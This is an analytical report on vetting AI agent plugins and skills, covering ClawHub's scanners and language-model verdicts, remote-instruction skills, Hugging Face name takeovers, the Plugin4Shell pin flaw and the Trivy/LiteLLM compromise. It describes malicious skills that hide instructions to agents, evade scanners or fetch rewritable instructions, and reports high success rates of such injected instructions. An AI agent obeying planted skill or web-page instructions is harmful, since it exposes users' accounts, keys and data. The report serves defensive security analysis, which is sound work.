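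### Sagan's argument about extra guards

If users relax, an obvious remedy is to add another layer of approval. The political scientist Scott Sagan attacked this kind of reasoning in a 2004 article on nuclear sites, *The Problem of Redundancy Problem*, which warned that adding guards could leave a site less secure. Ghaffarzadegan, in *How a System Backfires*, sets out the three mechanisms:

- Common-mode faults. A second engine keeps an aircraft flying if the first one stops, but each added engine is another that could catch fire and destroy the aircraft. Each added guard could likewise be a terrorist's accomplice.
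- Shirking. People do less when they believe that someone else will do the job.
- Overcompensation. People who feel safer take bigger risks, which can use up the added safety.

All three have counterparts in approval systems: the antivirus update that deleted DigiCert's root certificates, catalogues that each leave the scanning to the others, and users who give an approved component more authority.

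How much any of this matters depends on its strength, and the nuclear security scholar Matthew Bunn, in *Thinking about How Many Guards Will Do the Job* (2004), objected that nobody had measured it. In Sagan's illustration of shirking, a lone guard is 75% effective, and each further guard takes 15 percentage points off everybody. Bunn kept the starting point and made each further guard multiply everyone's effectiveness by 0.85 or 0.95. The chance that at least one guard succeeds, if they act independently, then works out as follows:

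| Guards | Minus 15 points each | Times 0.85 each | Times 0.95 each |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 75% | 75% | 75% |
| 2 | 84% | 87% | 92% |
| 3 | 83% | 90% | 97% |
| 4 | 76% | 92% | 98% |
| 5 | 56% | 92% | 99% |
| 6 | 0% | 91% | 99% |

Under Sagan's assumption, a third guard already does more harm than good. Under the mildest assumption, each added guard in this range helps, though the fourth adds very little. Bunn thought the multiplying versions more realistic, because many sites employ large guard forces and do not seem to have found them useless. A site with a larger force can also require two people to be present for any critical task, and one traitor among 20 guards matters less than one among five.

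Other critics went further. The engineer George Apostolakis, in *Redundancy and nuclear security* (2004), thought redundancy as Sagan discussed it had little relevance to nuclear security. Ghaffarzadegan also reports Yellman's objection that Sagan had overstated redundancy's pitfalls. In Ghaffarzadegan's own computer simulation, common-mode faults made redundancy backfire, and shirking led to wasted effort. Overcompensation did not backfire on its own, but it made the system more vulnerable to a common-mode fault. The simulation took its mechanisms from Sagan, so it can show that his argument is coherent but not that real guards behave this way. Sagan seems to have accepted that such evidence was lacking. At a panel whose transcript was published by CISAC (2017), a Stanford research centre, he recalled that the exchange with Bunn had made both of them realise how little good empirical work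 existed on insider threats.

Bunn proposed collecting data from exercises in which mock attackers try to break in. Approvers of software can run such tests far more cheaply by planting flaws, as Van Goethem and colleagues did. Approvers could plant flaws in components and count how many get past one reviewer, two reviewers who know about each other, and two who don't. If more flaws got past the pair who know about each other than the pair who don't, that would be direct evidence of shirking.

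### From people to AI agents

All of these studies tested people or websites, so they are weak evidence of how an AI agent responds to a tool labelled "official" or "verified". An agent doesn't get bored, and it may have no close equivalent of the attention that Parasuraman and Manzey describe. It might inspect every tool equally thoroughly, or it might have learned from its training text that official things are safe and skip the inspection every time.

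Agents have a clear disadvantage over people in telling a real approval mark from a fake one. Chrome draws the padlock in a part of the window that a website can't write to, so a person has at least some way to distinguish it from a picture of a padlock on the page. An agent often receives a tool's name, description and any label as text, and the tool's author usually wrote the description. Unless the agent's software keeps the registry's verdict separate from that text, an attacker can make a tool appear approved by writing "verified" in its description.

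An experiment could test this by giving agents the same flawed tool many times, labelling it "official" in a random half of the runs, and counting how often they read the code or ask the user before running it. Detecting a fall in these checks from 50% to 40% of runs would take only about 385 automated runs with the label and as many without it. A matching experiment on developers would record whether they open the code that an agent proposes to install. Both experiments would need sound tools as well as flawed ones, because otherwise an agent that refuses everything would look careful.

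## ClawHub: what a clean scan of an agent skill shows

Edelman had to use another company's data to assess how reliable TRUSTe's seal was. ClawHub, a registry of skills for AI agents, has published the scan results behind 67,453 of its verdicts, so outsiders can examine them directly. ClawHub serves OpenClaw, an open-source agent that people run on their own computers and often connect to their email, messages and calendars. A skill has the same access to these as the agent does.

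### A catalogue with almost no review

ClawHub was at first open and lightly moderated, according to the security news feed Secure Blink, which dates the first wave of malicious uploads to 27 January 2026. Within a week, the security company Koi (2026) had examined all 2,857 skills on ClawHub and found that 341 (12%) were malicious. Most posed as useful tools, including 111 for cryptocurrency and 57 for YouTube, and tried to get password-stealing programs onto the user's computer.

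Koi attributed 335 of the 341 malicious skills to a single campaign, so the 12% mainly reflects how many skills one group of attackers uploaded. Without that group, the share would have been about 0.2%. The audit is still good evidence of what can happen without vetting, because nothing stopped one group from filling more than a tenth of the catalogue in a few days. The group's skills worked in nearly identical ways, so even a crude comparison of new uploads might have exposed them.

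The audit counted listings, not installations, so it doesn't show how many people the skills harmed. Twenty-nine of the skills had names that imitated the name ClawHub, often with a typo, and an attacker who uploads that many variants probably expects few people to install each one.

OpenClaw's creator responded by adding a way for users to report skills. By 16 February, Koi had raised its count to 824 malicious skills in a catalogue of more than 10,700. The new ones included fake security scanners, and Koi had just published a security scanner of its own as a ClawHub skill.

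### How ClawHub scans a skill

That same month, ClawHub began sending skills to VirusTotal, a service that runs files past about 70 antivirus engines. OpenClaw described the procedure:

1. ClawHub packs the skill's files into an archive and computes its hash.
2. It looks up the hash in VirusTotal's database, in case VirusTotal has already analysed the same archive.
3. If there is no earlier analysis, ClawHub uploads the archive. A language model reads the instructions and scripts and summarises what they would do.
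4. ClawHub automatically approves a skill that the model considers benign, puts a warning on a suspicious one, and blocks downloads of a malicious one.
5. It scans every active skill again each day.

OpenClaw told users that "a clean scan doesn't mean a skill is safe". Its maintainers also warned that a skill with cleverly hidden instructions to the agent might pass the scan, according to The Hacker News' *Malicious ClawHub Skills* (2026).

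ClawHub later added its own reviewer, a language-model agent called ClawScan, and in June 2026 it announced a third scanner, NVIDIA's SkillSpector. All three scanners (VirusTotal, SkillSpector and OpenClaw's own pattern-matching program) now examine each new version before publication. ClawScan then reviews their results along with the skill's origin and moderation history. It labels the skill clean, suspicious or malicious, and writes a Skill Card that summarises who published the skill and what it can do. SkillSpector's findings can influence the verdict but can't block a skill on their own.

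ClawHub runs this process on thousands of publications a day, more than a human reviewer could check. For most skills, the language model's verdict is therefore the only assessment before users install them.

### Three scanners that rarely agree

*ClawHub Security Signals* (Koc, Rivera and colleagues, 2026) compared the three scanners on the latest public version of every skill that had a usable verdict on 31 May 2026. The researchers work for OpenClaw and NVIDIA, which run two of the scanners. They had expected the results to overlap a lot.

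| Scanner | Skills flagged | Share of all 67,453 |
|---|---|---|
| VirusTotal | 5,225 | 7.7% |
| Pattern matching (static analysis) | 4,434 | 6.6% |
| SkillSpector | 32,856 | 48.7% |

No two scanners agreed on more than 10.4% of their combined flags. Only 468 skills, or 0.69% of the catalogue, had flags from all three. Of the 35,600 skills with at least one flag, 81.9% had a flag from only one scanner.

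The scanners disagree largely because they check for different things. VirusTotal looks mainly for known malware in a skill's files. Static analysis searches the text and code for risky patterns, such as exposed passwords or commands that delete files. SkillSpector uses fixed rules and a language model to assess whether a skill requests more power than its purpose requires, or does things its description doesn't mention. OpenClaw gives the example of a skill that is described as summarising a user's logs but also sends them to someone else. Its script may contain no known malware, so an antivirus engine may not flag it. None of the three scanners fully observes what a skill does when it runs.

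The headline figures slightly overstate the disagreement between scanners. SkillSpector flagged nearly half of all skills and accounts for 91% of those flagged by only one scanner. Even if it had flagged every skill that VirusTotal did, the overlap would have been only 15.9% of the skills flagged by either. VirusTotal and static analysis are a fairer comparison because they flagged similar numbers of skills. They flagged 586 of the same skills, only modestly more than the 344 or so expected by chance.

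ClawHub has to turn these results into one decision, and the published figures show how badly simple voting would work:

| Rule for blocking a skill | Skills blocked | Blocked among the 206 that ClawScan called malicious |
|---|---|---|
| Any scanner flags it | 35,600 | 156 |
| At least two flag it | 6,447 | 34 at most |
| All three flag it | 468 | 12 at most |

Blocking every skill that any scanner flags would remove more than half the catalogue and still miss 50 of the 206. Blocking a skill only when the scanners agree on the flag would miss nearly all of them.

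### A language model as judge

ClawScan rated 61.9% of the skills clean, 37.8% suspicious and 0.3% malicious. VirusTotal had flagged 150 of the 206 malicious ones. In the 50 cases that no scanner had flagged, ClawScan relied on the skill's origin, metadata and moderation history.

SkillSpector flagged only 14 of the 206 malicious skills, a rate about a seventh of its usual one. Koc and colleagues attribute this to its focus on instructions instead of bundled code. That would explain why it flagged malicious skills no more often than others, but not why it flagged them less often. Part of the reason may be that the researchers counted a missing result as no flag. SkillSpector had no usable result for 1,247 skills, which could include many of the malicious ones.

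ClawScan's labels are only a rough guide to danger. "Suspicious" means someone should review the skill before trusting it. One skill with this label controls Roku televisions and comes from a known OpenClaw maintainer, but it can receive commands through channels that its description doesn't properly disclose. In February, an earlier reviewing model gave the same label to a skill for models from DeepSeek, a Chinese AI company. ClawHub (2026) described that skill as "incomplete and inconsistent rather than actively malicious". The "malicious" label can also reflect a policy decision. One skill received it for openly promoting ways around websites' defences against bots, although the skill might not harm the person who installs it.

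Nobody has published a check of these verdicts against human judgement. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 produced 99.6% of them after reading the scanners' results, so agreement between a scanner and a verdict doesn't show that either is right. SkillSpector also relies partly on a language model and may make the same mistakes as GPT-5.5. Koc and colleagues acknowledge all this and call the verdicts a "silver standard". Their finding that the scanners disagree holds even if many verdicts are wrong, but their data can't show how many skills are malicious or which scanner is best.

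ClawHub also risks a common-mode failure because it uses one model, GPT-5.5, for nearly every verdict. If GPT-5.5 consistently misjudges one kind of skill, ClawHub will probably give the wrong verdict on every skill of that kind.

### Five malicious skills that stayed available

Unit 42, the research team of the security company Palo Alto Networks, studied ClawHub between February and May 2026, when VirusTotal and ClawScan were the main checks. It found five malicious skills that ClawHub had not blocked. Three delivered malware, including two that posed as assistants for financial traders.

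The other two exploited the agent's role as an adviser or a buyer. One offered to compare banks and brokerages, but steered users to links that earned its publisher a commission, and the publisher could change the links after installation. The second had agents pool cryptocurrency in its operator's wallet before a new token launched, and the operator planned to buy the token first, at the lowest price. A reviewer can recognise schemes like these only by asking who benefits from the skill's instructions.

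OpenClaw deleted all five skills and banned the accounts behind them. Another security company, JFrog, had publicly identified one of the malware skills in March, yet users could still download it in mid-May. ClawHub therefore had a problem with acting on public reports as well as with detecting malware.

Unit 42's count of five skills is a minimum and did not come from a random sample, so it offers little reassurance about a catalogue of tens of thousands. Palo Alto Networks also has an interest in the subject because it sells security software, including Koi's product. Koi's audit and Unit 42's research therefore no longer come from commercially separate companies. But OpenClaw deleted the skills, which suggests that the findings were sound.

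Skills.sh, a larger registry that uses several outside scanners, has had similar trouble. ThreatRoundup's *Fake ‘Improved’ Claude Skills Are Planting a Windows Trojan* (2026) reports on a campaign that the firm AIR Security described in November. One malicious skill was still listed on Skills.sh as having passed three separate audits. Three passes provide much less assurance than they would if the scanners' misses were independent, because attackers have every reason to upload skills that all the scanners will miss. If the misses were independent and each scanner missed 20% of malicious skills, only 0.8% would get past all three.

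### Scanners that raise too many alarms

Scanners can also flag safe skills. Holzbauer, Schmidt and colleagues (2026), in *Context Matters*, collected 238,180 skills from three registries and GitHub. The registries' own scans flagged 46.8% of the skills on ClawHub as malicious or suspicious, compared with 23% on Skills.sh and 6% on SkillsDirectory. ClawHub's rate seems too high for all the flagged skills to have been dangerous.

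The rates also depend heavily on the scanner. Of 27,111 Skills.sh skills examined by five scanners, at least one scanner flagged 8,402, but all five flagged only 33. On ClawHub, VirusTotal flagged 36.2% of the skills it had scanned when Holzbauer and colleagues collected their data, around March. By the end of May, Koc and colleagues put its rate at about 8%. A change in the scanner or in how the researchers counted its results seems more likely to explain the drop than an improvement in the skills.

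Holzbauer and colleagues suspected that scanners raise false alarms because they look at a skill in isolation. A command that seems alarming by itself may make sense in a project for managing servers. They took 2,887 skills that two scanners had both rated high-risk and had a language model compare each one with the documentation and code in the surrounding GitHub project. Only 15, or 0.52%, still looked suspicious. The check cost about a cent per skill.

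This is good evidence that many alarms are false, but 0.52% probably underestimates the real danger. A case counted as suspicious only if the skill matched its project and the project looked malicious, so a harmful skill slipped into a legitimate project would not have counted. In the campaign AIR Security described, attackers used a stolen access token to put malicious files into 20 real developers' projects. The model also read only a small part of each project. Two researchers separately reviewed 18 of the projects and judged all of them benign, but with a sample that small, up to about 15% could still be malicious.

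The study left ClawHub's skills out of the comparison because they have no linked GitHub project, so it doesn't show how many of ClawScan's 25,504 suspicious verdicts are false alarms. The number of warnings is a problem in any case. If one in 100 of those skills were harmful, someone who investigated every warning would do 99 pointless reviews for each harmful skill found, and would probably stop long before finding one. Once users ignore the warnings, a harmful skill marked "suspicious" is hardly safer than one marked "clean", because ClawHub leaves both available.

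### Did scanning reduce harm?

The fall from Koi's 12% malicious in early February to ClawScan's 0.3% at the end of May doesn't show a large improvement, because the two figures measure different things. Koi searched the whole catalogue for malicious skills that users could install, while ClawScan's 206 are malicious skills that ClawHub had already caught. Nobody has counted the malicious skills that ClawScan wrongly called clean or suspicious, which are the ones that can still hurt people.

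Koi's update allows a better comparison. If all 483 additional malicious skills were among the roughly 7,850 added to the catalogue since the first audit, about 6% of new skills were malicious, half the earlier rate of 12%. Scanning began during that period and may have helped. But one campaign accounted for nearly all the malicious skills in the first audit, so the rate could also have fallen because those attackers slowed down or because publicity attracted more honest authors.

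Scanning almost certainly reduced the share of skills that were malicious. The early attackers used a known family of malware, which antivirus engines are good at recognising, and blocking a skill prevents further downloads. The effect on total harm is less clear. ClawHub's catalogue grew 24-fold between early February and the end of May, so the malicious share would have had to fall below 0.5% to keep the number of malicious listings under Koi's original 341. Most of that growth would probably have happened without scanning, so it shouldn't be counted against the scanners. But if people installed more skills or read them less carefully because they were labelled "clean", the added exposure should be counted. There is no evidence either way on whether this happened.

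ClawHub could answer much of the question by having people review a random sample of the skills that ClawScan calls clean. If they found no malicious skills in a sample of 3,000, they could be 95% confident that fewer than 0.1% of the skills ClawScan calls clean are malicious. At the pace at which Liu and colleagues labelled skills by hand, this would take about one person-year, which organisations with NVIDIA's resources can afford. The review would be more reliable if the sampled skills were also run in a sandbox and their behaviour recorded. Koc and colleagues recognise this benefit but consider sandboxing too expensive for a whole registry.

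ClawHub could also help by publishing, for each malicious skill, when it appeared, when it was blocked, how many people installed it in between, and whether a scanner or an outsider found it. The timing matters because a scanner that catches most malicious skills within minutes prevents far more harm than one that catches the same number after a month.

### What "clean" can honestly mean

On ClawHub, "clean" means that a language model processed the available scan results for one version of a skill and classified it as not needing a warning to users. Of the 41,743 skills that ClawScan labeled clean, 15,273 (37%) still had a flag from at least one scanner, including 1,847 that VirusTotal had flagged.

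Overruling a scanner can be the right decision. One skill that was rated clean copies a user's meeting notes to local files, using the login that the notes program has already stored. SkillSpector gave it a risk score of 100 because of its access, but users are told what the skill does, and it needs that access to be useful. Whether someone should install it depends on how confidential their meetings are, which ClawScan can't assess.

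Sometimes one of the scans doesn't finish. The audit page for ClawHub's *memory-keeper*, a plugin that stores conversations, shows that all 63 antivirus engines found it clean, but that SkillSpector, the check designed for risks specific to agents, "could not complete". The summary at the top doesn't mention the incomplete scan and still describes the plugin's access as fitting its purpose.

ClawHub is more candid than TRUSTe was. On its page for the *OpenClaw DeepSeek Provider*, ClawHub warns that a benign verdict "does not guarantee the plugin is risk-free" and advises users to look at the access the plugin requests. The warning appears next to the verdict, where people may read it, but an agent that receives only the word "benign" from the registry will not get it.

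### DeepSeek's planned plugin store

DeepSeek has so far left the reviewing of plugins to its users. Its agent program, Harness, had 1.54 million daily users in early November 2026 and about 35,000 third-party plugins, according to TechNode's *DeepSeek plans official plugin marketplace as Harness daily users reach 1.54 million* (2026). Around 60% of active users had created or installed at least one plugin. Harness has no official store yet, so users add catalogues run by third parties, according to 凤凰网's Chinese news report *DeepSeek Harness插件系统被吐槽 负责人承诺升级* (2026).

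DeepSeek's *Safe Use Policy* tells users to install only plugins, skills and MCP servers that "come from trusted sources and have been reviewed", but doesn't name any reviewers. It also recommends running Harness in a virtual machine or container with restricted privileges, which would limit the damage from a bad plugin whether or not anyone had reviewed it. In September, 雷峰网's *我们拆了 1.1 万个 DeepSeek Harness 插件，发现官方几乎没有建立插件治理机制*, a Chinese investigation of about 11,000 plugins, concluded that DeepSeek had almost no system for governing them.

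DeepSeek now plans an official plugin store. The head of Harness presented it mainly as a remedy for plugins that stop working after updates, and TechNode adds that DeepSeek is working on plugin security. Neither report describes a review process, so users may assume that plugins in an official store are checked more than DeepSeek intends. DeepSeek still has the chance, which ClawHub missed, to have people review a random sample of plugins before the store opens and another a few months later, and to record how many users install each plugin and how often they look at its code.

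## Skills, plugins and models that changed after approval

A reviewer who approves a plugin for a store such as DeepSeek's examines the files as they are at the time. The store then lists the plugin under a name, and people install it by that name, perhaps months later. If someone has changed the files behind the name in the meantime, users get unreviewed content under an approved name.

Web certificates also approve a name, but this does less harm because the certificate authority never judged the site's content. A shop can rewrite its pages every hour under the same certificate. A registry that scans a skill does judge its content, so if it attaches the verdict to the skill's name, the verdict is out of date as soon as the content changes.

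What a name delivers can change in several ways:

- The content changes. The publisher releases a new version, honest or not, under the old name.
- The owner changes. Someone else gets control of the account or repository (the online project that holds the files), for example by stealing a password or registering a name that its owner gave up.
- The remote instructions change. The approved files stay the same, but they tell the agent to read a web page, and someone rewrites the page.

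Such changes gradually reduce the benefit of a review. In the risk ratio's first example, the approver cut the share of bad components from 1% to 0.1%. If 0.5% of good components then turn bad each year, reviewed or not, and nobody notices, about 1.1% of approved components are bad after two years, compared with 2.0% of the others. The approver's advantage has shrunk from a factor of ten to less than two. If users relax and exposure triples as before, R rises from 1.2 to about 6.6. The 0.5% is illustrative, and the real rate may be higher for approved components, because attackers gain more from taking over something that many people have already installed.

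### A skill that passed every scanner

In June 2026, as a test on real users, the security company AIR put a fake skill in a popular marketplace and promoted it with an Instagram advertisement, according to Constantin (2026) in *A fake AI agent skill passed every security scanner*. The skill contained no malicious code, but it sent agents to a web page that AIR could rewrite. Every scanner AIR tried, including Cisco's and NVIDIA's, marked the skill safe. AIR then changed the instructions on the page. By AIR's count, the skill reached about 26,000 agents, some of them on corporate accounts. AIR designed the payload to be harmless, and it collected only the user's email address.

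The scanners classified the skill as safe, but "unknown" would have been more accurate because the skill's behaviour depended on a page that the publisher could change at any time. The files themselves stayed harmless, so scanning them again every day, as ClawHub does, would have found nothing new. A scanner would also have to check the page each time, and even that would show only what the page contained at that moment.

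If the new instructions had been malicious, many agents would probably have followed them. Daniel Vaughan's *Malicious Skill Files and the Agent Plugins Supply Chain* (2026) cites a study by Yang and colleagues that used 2,826 malicious skill files. The attacks succeeded about 96% of the time on Google's Gemini CLI and 72% to 74% of the time on another coding agent, Qwen Code. Those instructions were in the skills themselves. An agent might be less likely to follow instructions on a web page, but a skill that tells it to follow the page removes much of that difference.

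The figure of 26,000 deserves more caution than the method. AIR did the counting, and Constantin reports the number as AIR's claim. Because AIR also advertised the skill, we can't tell from the figure how many people installed it because a marketplace or scanner had approved it. AIR's September 2026 report, *Plugin4Shell*, says the company "seized control of over 26,000 agents", which is a strong description of collecting email addresses, even if the same access might have allowed far more. AIR sells a marketplace and a filter for agent add-ons, and the same report says that customers of both were safe from the flaw it describes.

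### Skills whose repositories changed hands

Marketplaces often list a plugin or skill but leave its files in the publisher's own repository, so whoever controls the repository decides what users get. AIR reports that 925 skills already in use were at least vulnerable to this kind of takeover. In its summary, AIR describes them as "hijacked out from under their maintainers", with 134,000 agents affected, but it is unclear whether criminals had taken over the skills or AIR's researchers had found that someone could.

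The first would be a mass attack and the second a warning. Either way, the average is about 145 agents per skill, so most of these skills were probably small projects that few people were watching. This count also comes from AIR. The underlying problem is easier to accept because another security company had already demonstrated it with AI models.

### Re-registered model names on Hugging Face

Hugging Face is a public hub where developers share AI models. Programs fetch a model by its author's account name and the model's title. In 2025 Unit 42 reported that when an organisation deleted its account, Hugging Face made the account name available again. Anyone could then register it and upload a different model under the old title, and every program that still used that account name and title would fetch the new model.

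If the owner deletes the account, programs that depend on its models stop working, which gives users some warning. But if the owner first transfers the models to another account, as might happen when one company buys another, Hugging Face redirects requests from the old name to the new one. Programs keep working, so users get no warning and have no reason to update their code. If a stranger later registers the old name, the stranger's model takes precedence over the redirect, again without interruption.

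Unit 42 found such names in catalogues that customers had more reason to trust. Google's Vertex AI and Microsoft's Azure AI Foundry both let customers pick a model from a list and run it on the provider's cloud. Both lists included Hugging Face models whose authors had deleted their accounts. The researchers took over an abandoned name from each list and supplied a model containing their own code. When the cloud service deployed the model, they gained access to the environment where it ran. On Google's cloud this was a container with limited scope, but on Microsoft's they also got the permissions of the customer's endpoint, which gave them initial access to that customer's environment. They removed the code after the demonstration.

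Google put a green tick beside some models to show it had verified that they could run on Vertex AI. A customer could easily mistake the tick for a judgement about safety, as many Chrome users did with the padlock. Unit 42's replacement model did run on Vertex AI, so the tick was still accurate about that.

A Vertex AI customer relied on Google, Google relied on a name at Hugging Face, and the name belonged to whoever had registered it last. Browser users had depended on MCS Holdings just as indirectly. Google offered the model in a more trusted setting without checking that it was still the same model, so its catalogue could increase risk even if Google had chosen the original carefully. Kaggle, a data science site that Google also owns, offered thousands of models from Hugging Face, and Unit 42 found several with the same weakness. Thousands of open-source projects also had vulnerable code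 that referred to such names, but that does not show how many victims there were.

A model name written into a program has no expiry date, so old names can stay in use for a long time. By contrast, when a domain changes hands, the previous owner's certificate eventually expires, and from 2029 it will do so within 47 days.

Unit 42 reported the problem to Google in February 2025. Google now scans its catalogue daily for models whose authors have disappeared and prevents customers from deploying them. This leaves an abandoned name exposed for a day at most, unless someone takes it over before the next scan. A scan that looks only for missing authors would not detect the takeover, so it also needs to check that the author, or preferably the model itself, has not changed.

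Unit 42 describes no comparable fix at Microsoft or Hugging Face, and it wrote that the risk remained after it had spoken to all three companies. Hugging Face could remove most of the risk by never reissuing a name under which someone had published a model. A few people would be unable to reclaim an old name, which seems a minor drawback.

### Approving the content instead of the name

Unit 42 recommends pinning, which means accepting only one exact version of a component, identified by a hash of its content. Hugging Face models and many agent plugins are stored in repositories that use Git, a program that records changes to files. Git computes a hash for each recorded version, called a commit, from its files and history. A program that requests a model by name alone gets whatever version is current, but if it specifies a commit, it should get that version or nothing.

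If a stranger registers an abandoned name and uploads a different model, a download that specifies the approved commit should fail, because the stranger's repository won't contain that commit. The failure causes an outage, but it also lets the developer know that something has changed.

A version number doesn't give this protection, because the author chooses it and can put "2.1.0" on two different sets of files. For sensitive systems, Unit 42 suggests that companies go beyond pinning and keep a scanned copy of the model in their own storage, where changes to the original can't affect it. It also tells developers to search their code for model names in unlikely places, such as default settings and comments.

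Marketplaces can pin plugins for their users. GitHub's documentation for Copilot CLI, its coding agent for the terminal, shows an optional field where a marketplace can list the approved commit for each plugin. In August 2026 Red Hat warned that updates to Claude Code plugins had no pin and no content hash, so anyone who reinstalled a plugin got whatever its repository then offered by default. The warning seems too general, since AIR found that Claude Code did accept pins, but it describes well what happens when a marketplace omits them.

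Pinning also delays security fixes, because users stay on the faulty version of a plugin until someone approves the new one and moves the pin. A marketplace can do this once for everybody, and automatic updates can then deliver the approved version. Copilot CLI, for instance, updates plugins from its built-in marketplace at the start of each session in a folder that the user trusts. Users get both the fixes and the review as long as the marketplace reviews each new version before moving the pin and nobody else can move it.

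Pins deal with two of the three kinds of change:

| What changed after approval | Do the files still match the approved hash? | Does a pin help, if the agent enforces it? |
|---|---|---|
| The publisher released a new version | No | Yes |
| A new owner replaced the files | No | Yes |
| Someone rewrote a page that the files refer to | Yes | No |

AIR's test skill would therefore have passed even a perfect hash check. A registry could refuse skills that take instructions from outside, or require a hash for every outside file they use. Either rule would also exclude skills that rely on frequently changing information, such as current documentation for a software product. For those skills, it makes more sense to limit what the agent can do after reading the outside content.

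### Plugin4Shell

A pin works only if the installing program compares what it received with what it requested. In September 2026, AIR reported that four major coding agents, Claude Code, OpenAI's Codex, GitHub Copilot and Gemini CLI, did not make this comparison, a flaw it named Plugin4Shell. Each agent requested the approved commit, but someone who controlled the plugin's repository could cause the agent to receive different files. The agent would then install those files and still record the plugin as the approved version.

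*Plugin4Shell* (Constantin, 2026) describes a short fix. After fetching the plugin, the agent must check which version it actually has and stop unless that version matches the pin.

The false record made the flaw worse because an administrator who did the usual check, looking up the installed version, would have found the approved hash. In the risk ratio, m would have been close to 1 for careful and careless users alike, unless they examined the installed files. When an agent updated its plugins automatically, the victim didn't have to click on anything.

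An attacker still had to control the plugin's repository. According to Digital Matters' *Plugin4Shell* (2026), the attacker could be a plugin author who turns malicious, someone who steals a maintainer's account or a new owner of the repository. Pinning was the industry's standard remedy for all three. The "millions of agents affected" in AIR's headline are agents that had the flaw, not agents that were attacked. AIR also calls Plugin4Shell the first supply-chain vulnerability in the AI agent ecosystem, which is an overstatement because Unit 42 had found a way to swap models in two cloud companies' catalogues more than a year earlier.

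AIR found the flaw in May 2026 and told all four companies in June. On 27 September, Digital Matters compared AIR's account with what the companies had published:

| Agent | Fix | Public evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | Version 2.1.179, released 16 June | Nine release notes, none about pins |
| Codex | Version 0.146.0 | A changelog entry about verifying plugin versions |
| GitHub Copilot | None reported | No changelog entry about such a check |
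| Gemini CLI | None planned | Google had moved consumer users to a different program in June |

The Codex changelog is the best confirmation from outside AIR, because OpenAI is unlikely to have added the check if Codex already made it. AIR reports that Anthropic confirmed its own fix on 17 June, and that Google replied on 4 August that it would not patch Gemini CLI because it was retiring the program. Anyone who continues to use Gemini CLI will therefore still have the flaw.

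The evidence on Copilot is thinner, consisting only of AIR's report and the absence of a changelog entry. GitHub states in its documentation that pinned installs are "immune to force-pushes or tag/branch moves", so later changes in the repository can't affect them. If AIR is right, Copilot requested the pinned version, but later changes could still affect what it installed.

By 18 September, none of the four companies had published a security advisory, according to a report in The Hacker News that Digital Matters cites. The flaw also had no CVE number, the public identifier that companies' scanning tools use to find vulnerable software. Digital Matters did its own search and found no advisory or CVE number.

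Anthropic had a good reason to stay silent in June, when an announcement could have alerted attackers to a flaw that was still open in other agents. That reason largely disappeared on 17 September, when AIR published its report. By then Anthropic had released many newer versions of Claude Code, so people who updated regularly were already protected. The silence mattered mainly to companies that install an update only when the release notes give them a reason to.

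### Where the check has to happen

Marketplaces could not repair Plugin4Shell themselves. AIR explains that a marketplace could reduce the danger for some agents by accepting only plugins from certain hosts, which in practice means GitHub. This would exclude other hosts that the agents officially support, and it would not protect Gemini CLI. A marketplace can publish the right hash, but only the program on the user's machine can compare it with the files that arrive. CNNIC's contract with MCS had a similar weakness, because it limited MCS to its own domains but browsers could not enforce the limit.

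Careful reviews by several marketplaces would not have helped either. Suppose ten marketplaces use different reviewers and scanners, so they rarely make the same mistake. If their users all run the same agent, and it doesn't enforce pins, anyone who controls a plugin's repository can bypass all ten reviews in the same way. This common-mode failure is in the agent, so a marketplace that examines only its own reviewers won't find it.

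Four rival agents had the same fault, so competition between them limited the damage less than one might expect. Gemini CLI failed in a slightly different way from the others, so the cause was not simply faulty code that everybody had copied. The developers all seem to have assumed that asking Git for a version was enough to get it. Separate companies can easily share such an assumption, especially when they build on the same tool.

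After the first fixes, how well an approval protected people depended on which agent they used. Copilot CLI also looks for marketplace files in the folder that Claude Code uses, so one catalogue can serve both agents. In late September, a pin in such a catalogue protected people with an up-to-date Claude Code but, as far as anyone had reported, not people with Copilot. The marketplace's operator could do little about this, just as Cloudflare could not make Windows reject Fina's certificates.

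Companies can now rely on plugins more heavily. GitHub (2026) announced in May 2026 that a company could choose plugins for Copilot CLI to install automatically when employees sign in. According to KBY Technologies' *GitHub Copilot Plugin-Only Setting and Agent 365 Audit Streaming*, in November GitHub also let administrators require skills, agents, hooks, MCP servers and extensions to come through plugins. Both options are sensible, because a security team can watch one route more easily than five. But they also increase the harm an attacker can do by replacing a plugin on the company's list with a malicious one, because the replacement reaches every employee covered by the policy, including those who would never have installed the plugin.

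A shared standard could lead many agents to check that a plugin's files are the ones that were approved, or to skip that check. On 6 August 2026, OpenAI, Microsoft, AWS, Vercel and Anysphere, which makes the coding tool Cursor, published a shared format called Agent Plugins 1.0, Daniel Vaughan reports. The format's description file can state a version number but has no field for a hash. Adding one there would achieve little, because someone who replaced the plugin's files could replace the hash too. The approver has to supply the hash separately. The companies could, however, require every agent that accepts an approver's hash to check the installed files against it. They could also publish a test that offers an agent a harmless plugin whose files don't match the hash, and the agent would fail if it installed the plugin.

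## Trivy and LiteLLM, 2026: a security scanner as the way in

In March 2026 attackers published altered versions of Trivy, a free scanner from the company Aqua Security that developers run to find known security holes in software they are about to release. The altered versions stole passwords and keys from the systems they ran on. One of those systems belonged to the makers of LiteLLM, a program many companies use to reach AI models. Five days later the attackers used a stolen key to publish malicious versions of LiteLLM.

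### Why a scanner can reach so much

Most software companies have a build system, a set of servers that runs whenever a developer changes the code. It downloads the libraries the program needs, runs tests, packages the result and often publishes it. To do this it needs secrets, such as a token for uploading new versions to a public registry or a key to the company's cloud account.

A scanner is usually one more step in the sequence. It has to read all the code, and it may need its own login to fetch private files. It runs unattended, perhaps dozens of times a day. If all the steps share one environment, the scanner can also read secrets that only the other steps need.

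Trivy acts as an approver, because its scan results often decide whether a build goes ahead, but it is also a component, since it is somebody else's code running with the company's authority. It can't usefully vet itself, because an altered Trivy that scanned its own files would report whatever the person who altered it wanted. A scanner's powers are easy to overlook, as were those of the support desk through which a thief reached DigiCert's certificates. After the attack, CERT-EU (2026), the cybersecurity service of the European Union's institutions, advised organisations to keep an inventory of the tools in their build systems and to verify the signatures on updates to them, which suggests that this was not yet common practice.

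### An unfinished clean-up at Aqua

In late February attackers exploited a misconfiguration in Trivy's build system on GitHub and extracted a privileged token. Aqua Security disclosed the breach on 1 March and replaced its credentials, but acknowledges in *Ongoing Investigation and Continued Remediation* (2026) that it missed some. According to the official description of the vulnerability, which Mondoo reproduces, Aqua also did not revoke all the old credentials at the same time. The replacement took a few days, during which the attackers could have used a still-valid old token to steal the new credentials.

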